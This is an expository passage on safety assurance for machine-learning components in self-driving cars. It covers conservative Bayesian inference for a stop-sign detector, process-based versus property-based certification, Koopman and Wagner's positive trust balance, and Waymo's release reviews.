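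Zhao and colleagues suggest getting the prior from another part of the car. A self-driving car usually has a simpler safety system that can bring it to a stop, which engineers may be able to build without machine learning and verify by conventional methods. In the stop-sign example, ordinary code might slow the car wherever a map shows a stop sign. The prior would then apply to the car's behaviour at stop signs, not to how often the detector misses them.

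### Assuming the worst prior

Part of the objection has a mathematical answer, called conservative Bayesian inference. Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and others developed it for conventional systems, such as those that shut down nuclear reactors, and Zhao and colleagues extended it to self-driving cars and to tests that include failures.

A standard Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible miss rate. Few assessors could defend one, and the details they add for convenience can determine the result when the tests contain few or no misses. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the beliefs the assessor can defend. In Zhao and colleagues' version, these are a confidence *θ* that the miss rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*, which must be stricter than the requirement *p*, and a lowest miss rate that current technology could achieve.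 Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim that the detector meets its requirement.

With no misses, the worst prior again has two kinds of detector. The good kind only just reaches the goal, which gives it the smallest chance of a clean run. The bad kind misses the requirement by a hair, which gives it the largest. After *n* clean approaches, the assessor can justify a confidence of

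$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

For the stop-sign detector, the number of clean approaches needed to justify 95% confidence in the limit of 1 in 1,000 is as follows:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Goal: 1 miss in 10,000 | Goal: 1 miss in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 830 | 1,494 |
| 0.5 | 3,270 | 5,885 |
| 0.1 | 5,710 | 10,276 |

The ordinary formula requires 2,995 clean approaches regardless of the records. A team that can defend the strongest prior in the table needs about 2,200 fewer, while a team with a weak prior needs more than 2,995. Of the two 95% figures, only the Bayesian one is a degree of belief in this detector. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths. The ordinary formula requires 275 million miles without a death, but an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer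 than human drivers needs 69 million, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

The saving in testing depends on believing that the detector is much better than it has to be. If an assessor is 90% confident only that it meets the limit of 1 in 1,000, clean tests can't be relied on to raise that confidence. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts 90% of the probability exactly at the limit and 10% just beyond it, and tests can't distinguish the two failure rates.

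Suppose that no current detector misses fewer than 1 sign in 100,000. For an assessor with a prior of 0.9 and a goal of 1 in 10,000, one miss during the test raises the total number of approaches needed from 830 to about 5,400. The ordinary formula requires 4,740 with one miss. The assessor needs more because, after a miss, the worst prior assumes that a good detector would hardly ever miss, so the miss counts as evidence that the detector is bad.

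Salako and Muhammad show that it also matters whether a detector misses a sign or reports one that isn't there. If the assessor can set a lower bound on the total error rate but can't rule out that a good detector makes only one kind of error, the first error can reduce the justifiable confidence to zero, and no later run of successes restores it. With a lower bound on the rate of each kind of error, confidence can recover, though in one of their examples this took about a thousand times as many successes as an analysis that ignored the difference required. So a supposedly cautious calculation can be too optimistic if the log doesn't record the type of each failure.

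The method removes unjustified assumptions about the shape of the prior, but the assessor must still supply *θ*. If the records justify only 0.5 and the assessor uses 0.9, the team will stop after 830 clean approaches believing it has 95% confidence when only 68% is justified. Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question, such as the average miss rate, because the result can then be too optimistic.

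The same caution applies to retraining. Zhao and colleagues add a parameter *φ*, the assessor's confidence that a new version fails no more often than the old one. If the old detector passed 830 approaches and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse, the old tests count in full. At 99% confidence, the new detector needs about 240 failure-free approaches of its own. At 80% it needs about 2,200, which is more than the old one needed because the strong prior belonged to the old detector.

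Zhao and colleagues apply the same formula to changes of surroundings, such as when summer tests have to support a claim about winter. The brake supplier tested only from April to November, so few assessors would be confident that the detector misses no more signs in winter than in those months. If *φ* is at or below 1 − *θ*, which is 0.1 for a prior of 0.9, the summer tests justify no confidence about winter.

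### Whether one kind can replace the other

In this calculation, a good process shortens the test required. Safety engineers can instead make two separate claims in the assurance argument, so that a good process never shortens the test. The first is that the model meets a numerical target at a stated level of confidence, which only tests on fresh data can support. The second is that the developers reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable, which they support with data checks, training choices and studies of the model's errors.

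Under this arrangement, a detector that misses 5 signs in 1,000 is unacceptable however careful the data work was, even if nobody could build a better one. A detector that passes its tests can also be unacceptable if its developers ignored an easy improvement. The second claim is the weak one, because nobody knows how much data checking is enough. Developers would stop when further effort brings little benefit, and a team with few ideas will reach that point early. Still, the claim gives people a reason to look for snow-covered signs after the detector has passed its tests.

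Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues wrote *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) for a French-Canadian research programme whose workgroup included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the railway company SNCF. They distinguish process-based certification, in which completing a prescribed development process counts as assurance, from property-based certification, in which the applicant shows that the product has the required properties. They say that the two are "not exclusive and can be combined". With property-based certification, they find it difficult to prove that the chosen properties cover everything certification is meant to achieve.

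They propose eight properties that they consider necessary but not sufficient, including robustness, data quality, explainability and auditability. Under the swap test, data quality and auditability concern the pipeline, and robustness concerns the trained model. None of the eight is a failure rate, so a regulator who adopted the list would still have to ask for one.

Burton and Herd conclude that a sound argument about machine learning needs both qualitative reasoning and quantitative evidence, and that developers should keep refining it after release. They acknowledge that when an argument mixes the two, it is "not always obvious" what level of remaining risk has been established, and that the answer often depends on expert judgement and on chains of reasoning borrowed from safety standards. They add that industry has no agreed set of methods for evaluating a learned component in a safety-critical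 role. A Bayesian calculation at least lets readers see how much the result depends on judgement, since anyone can change the prior and recalculate.

### Releasing before the evidence is complete

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) doubt that any affordable combination of evidence will settle the question before release. They imagine a developer with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data to feed the simulations, and 10 million miles of road tests without an incident. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recorded data. If there are 100 such kinds of event, about 37 will be missing from the data, and cars on the road will meet one of these about every 2.7 million miles.

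Such a developer may reasonably expect the car to be safe without being at all sure. Koopman and Wagner would allow release on that expectation if the developer has tested the car as much as is practicable, has engineered it rigorously, has a strong safety culture, and will use feedback from the road to reduce the uncertainty. They call this a positive trust balance. They accept less confidence at release than traditional safety engineering does, and ask for much stricter monitoring afterwards.

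Here evidence about engineering rigour is mostly useful for ruling out trust. Koopman and Wagner say that best practices "are not a panacea", but that it is hard to defend a car built with questionable ones. Their example of a bad practice is training a model on the data meant for validating its safety. In the Bayesian calculation, this would invalidate the tests and lower the prior, while avoiding such mistakes would raise the prior only a little.

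Other road users bear the uncertainty while the developer reduces it. Koopman and Wagner therefore say that developers should start with small pilot fleets and act on near misses, without waiting for crashes to accumulate. They also say that their approach does not allow developers to set low standards before release because they expect updates to fix the bugs. But positive trust balance depends most on the company monitoring its cars properly after release, and on the day of release the only evidence that it will do so is evidence about the company and its processes.

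Monitoring would work well for the stop-sign detector. A fleet that passes 3,000 stop signs a day would make 30,000 approaches in ten days, enough to distinguish a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 500. The team would have to leave the detector unchanged for those ten days and have an independent way to find the signs it missed.

Koopman and Wagner also point out that engineers can't trace a test of a learned component back to a design that people can read, which creates uncertainty that more data won't remove. When the brake code passes a test at 40 and 60 kilometres per hour, an engineer can read the code and see why it should pass at 50. When the detector finds a sign in light rain and in heavy rain, the engineer has to guess that it will also find one in moderate rain. Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, makes such doubts part of the argument. Salako and Muhammad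 summarise it as calling for assurance that is more rigorous, continues over time, deals explicitly with reasons to doubt a claim, and treats evidence probabilistically. They suggest that their conservative bounds could support individual claims inside such an argument, alongside process evidence.

### Waymo's release decisions

*Safe to Deploy*, a 2025 post by the American driverless-taxi company Waymo, describes how the company combines the two kinds of evidence. Waymo reviews its driving system before it releases a safety-relevant software update, expands to a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The accompanying paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), treats the review as an assessment of the risk that remains with each new deployment.

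Waymo's review applies twelve criteria meant to establish that the system meets its stated requirements, performs well in the places where it will drive, reduces known risks, and comes with monitoring that can catch new ones. The first two goals call mainly for product evidence, while the monitoring is process evidence. Waymo says that no single metric or method can evaluate safety, so the review combines qualitative and quantitative signals. A steering committee and a safety board help decide whether the remaining risk is in line with targets the company set beforehand.

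The criteria also contribute to a broader safety case, which contains further evidence about process and performance. After release, Waymo compares data from the road with its predictions. This resembles the Bayesian approach in that measurements revise a judgement made before release. However, committees make that judgement, and the evidence they weigh may not reduce to a single probability. Waymo reviews each safety-relevant update rather than simply carrying over the approval of an earlier version.

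Waymo employees wrote the paper and also make the release decisions, so outsiders have to trust that the committees apply the criteria strictly. Yet the procedure could produce the kind of record that assessors of learned components lack, because each release pairs a predicted level of risk with a measured one. With both figures for many releases, an outsider could count how often Waymo's process predicted the risk correctly and use that to set a prior for the next release.
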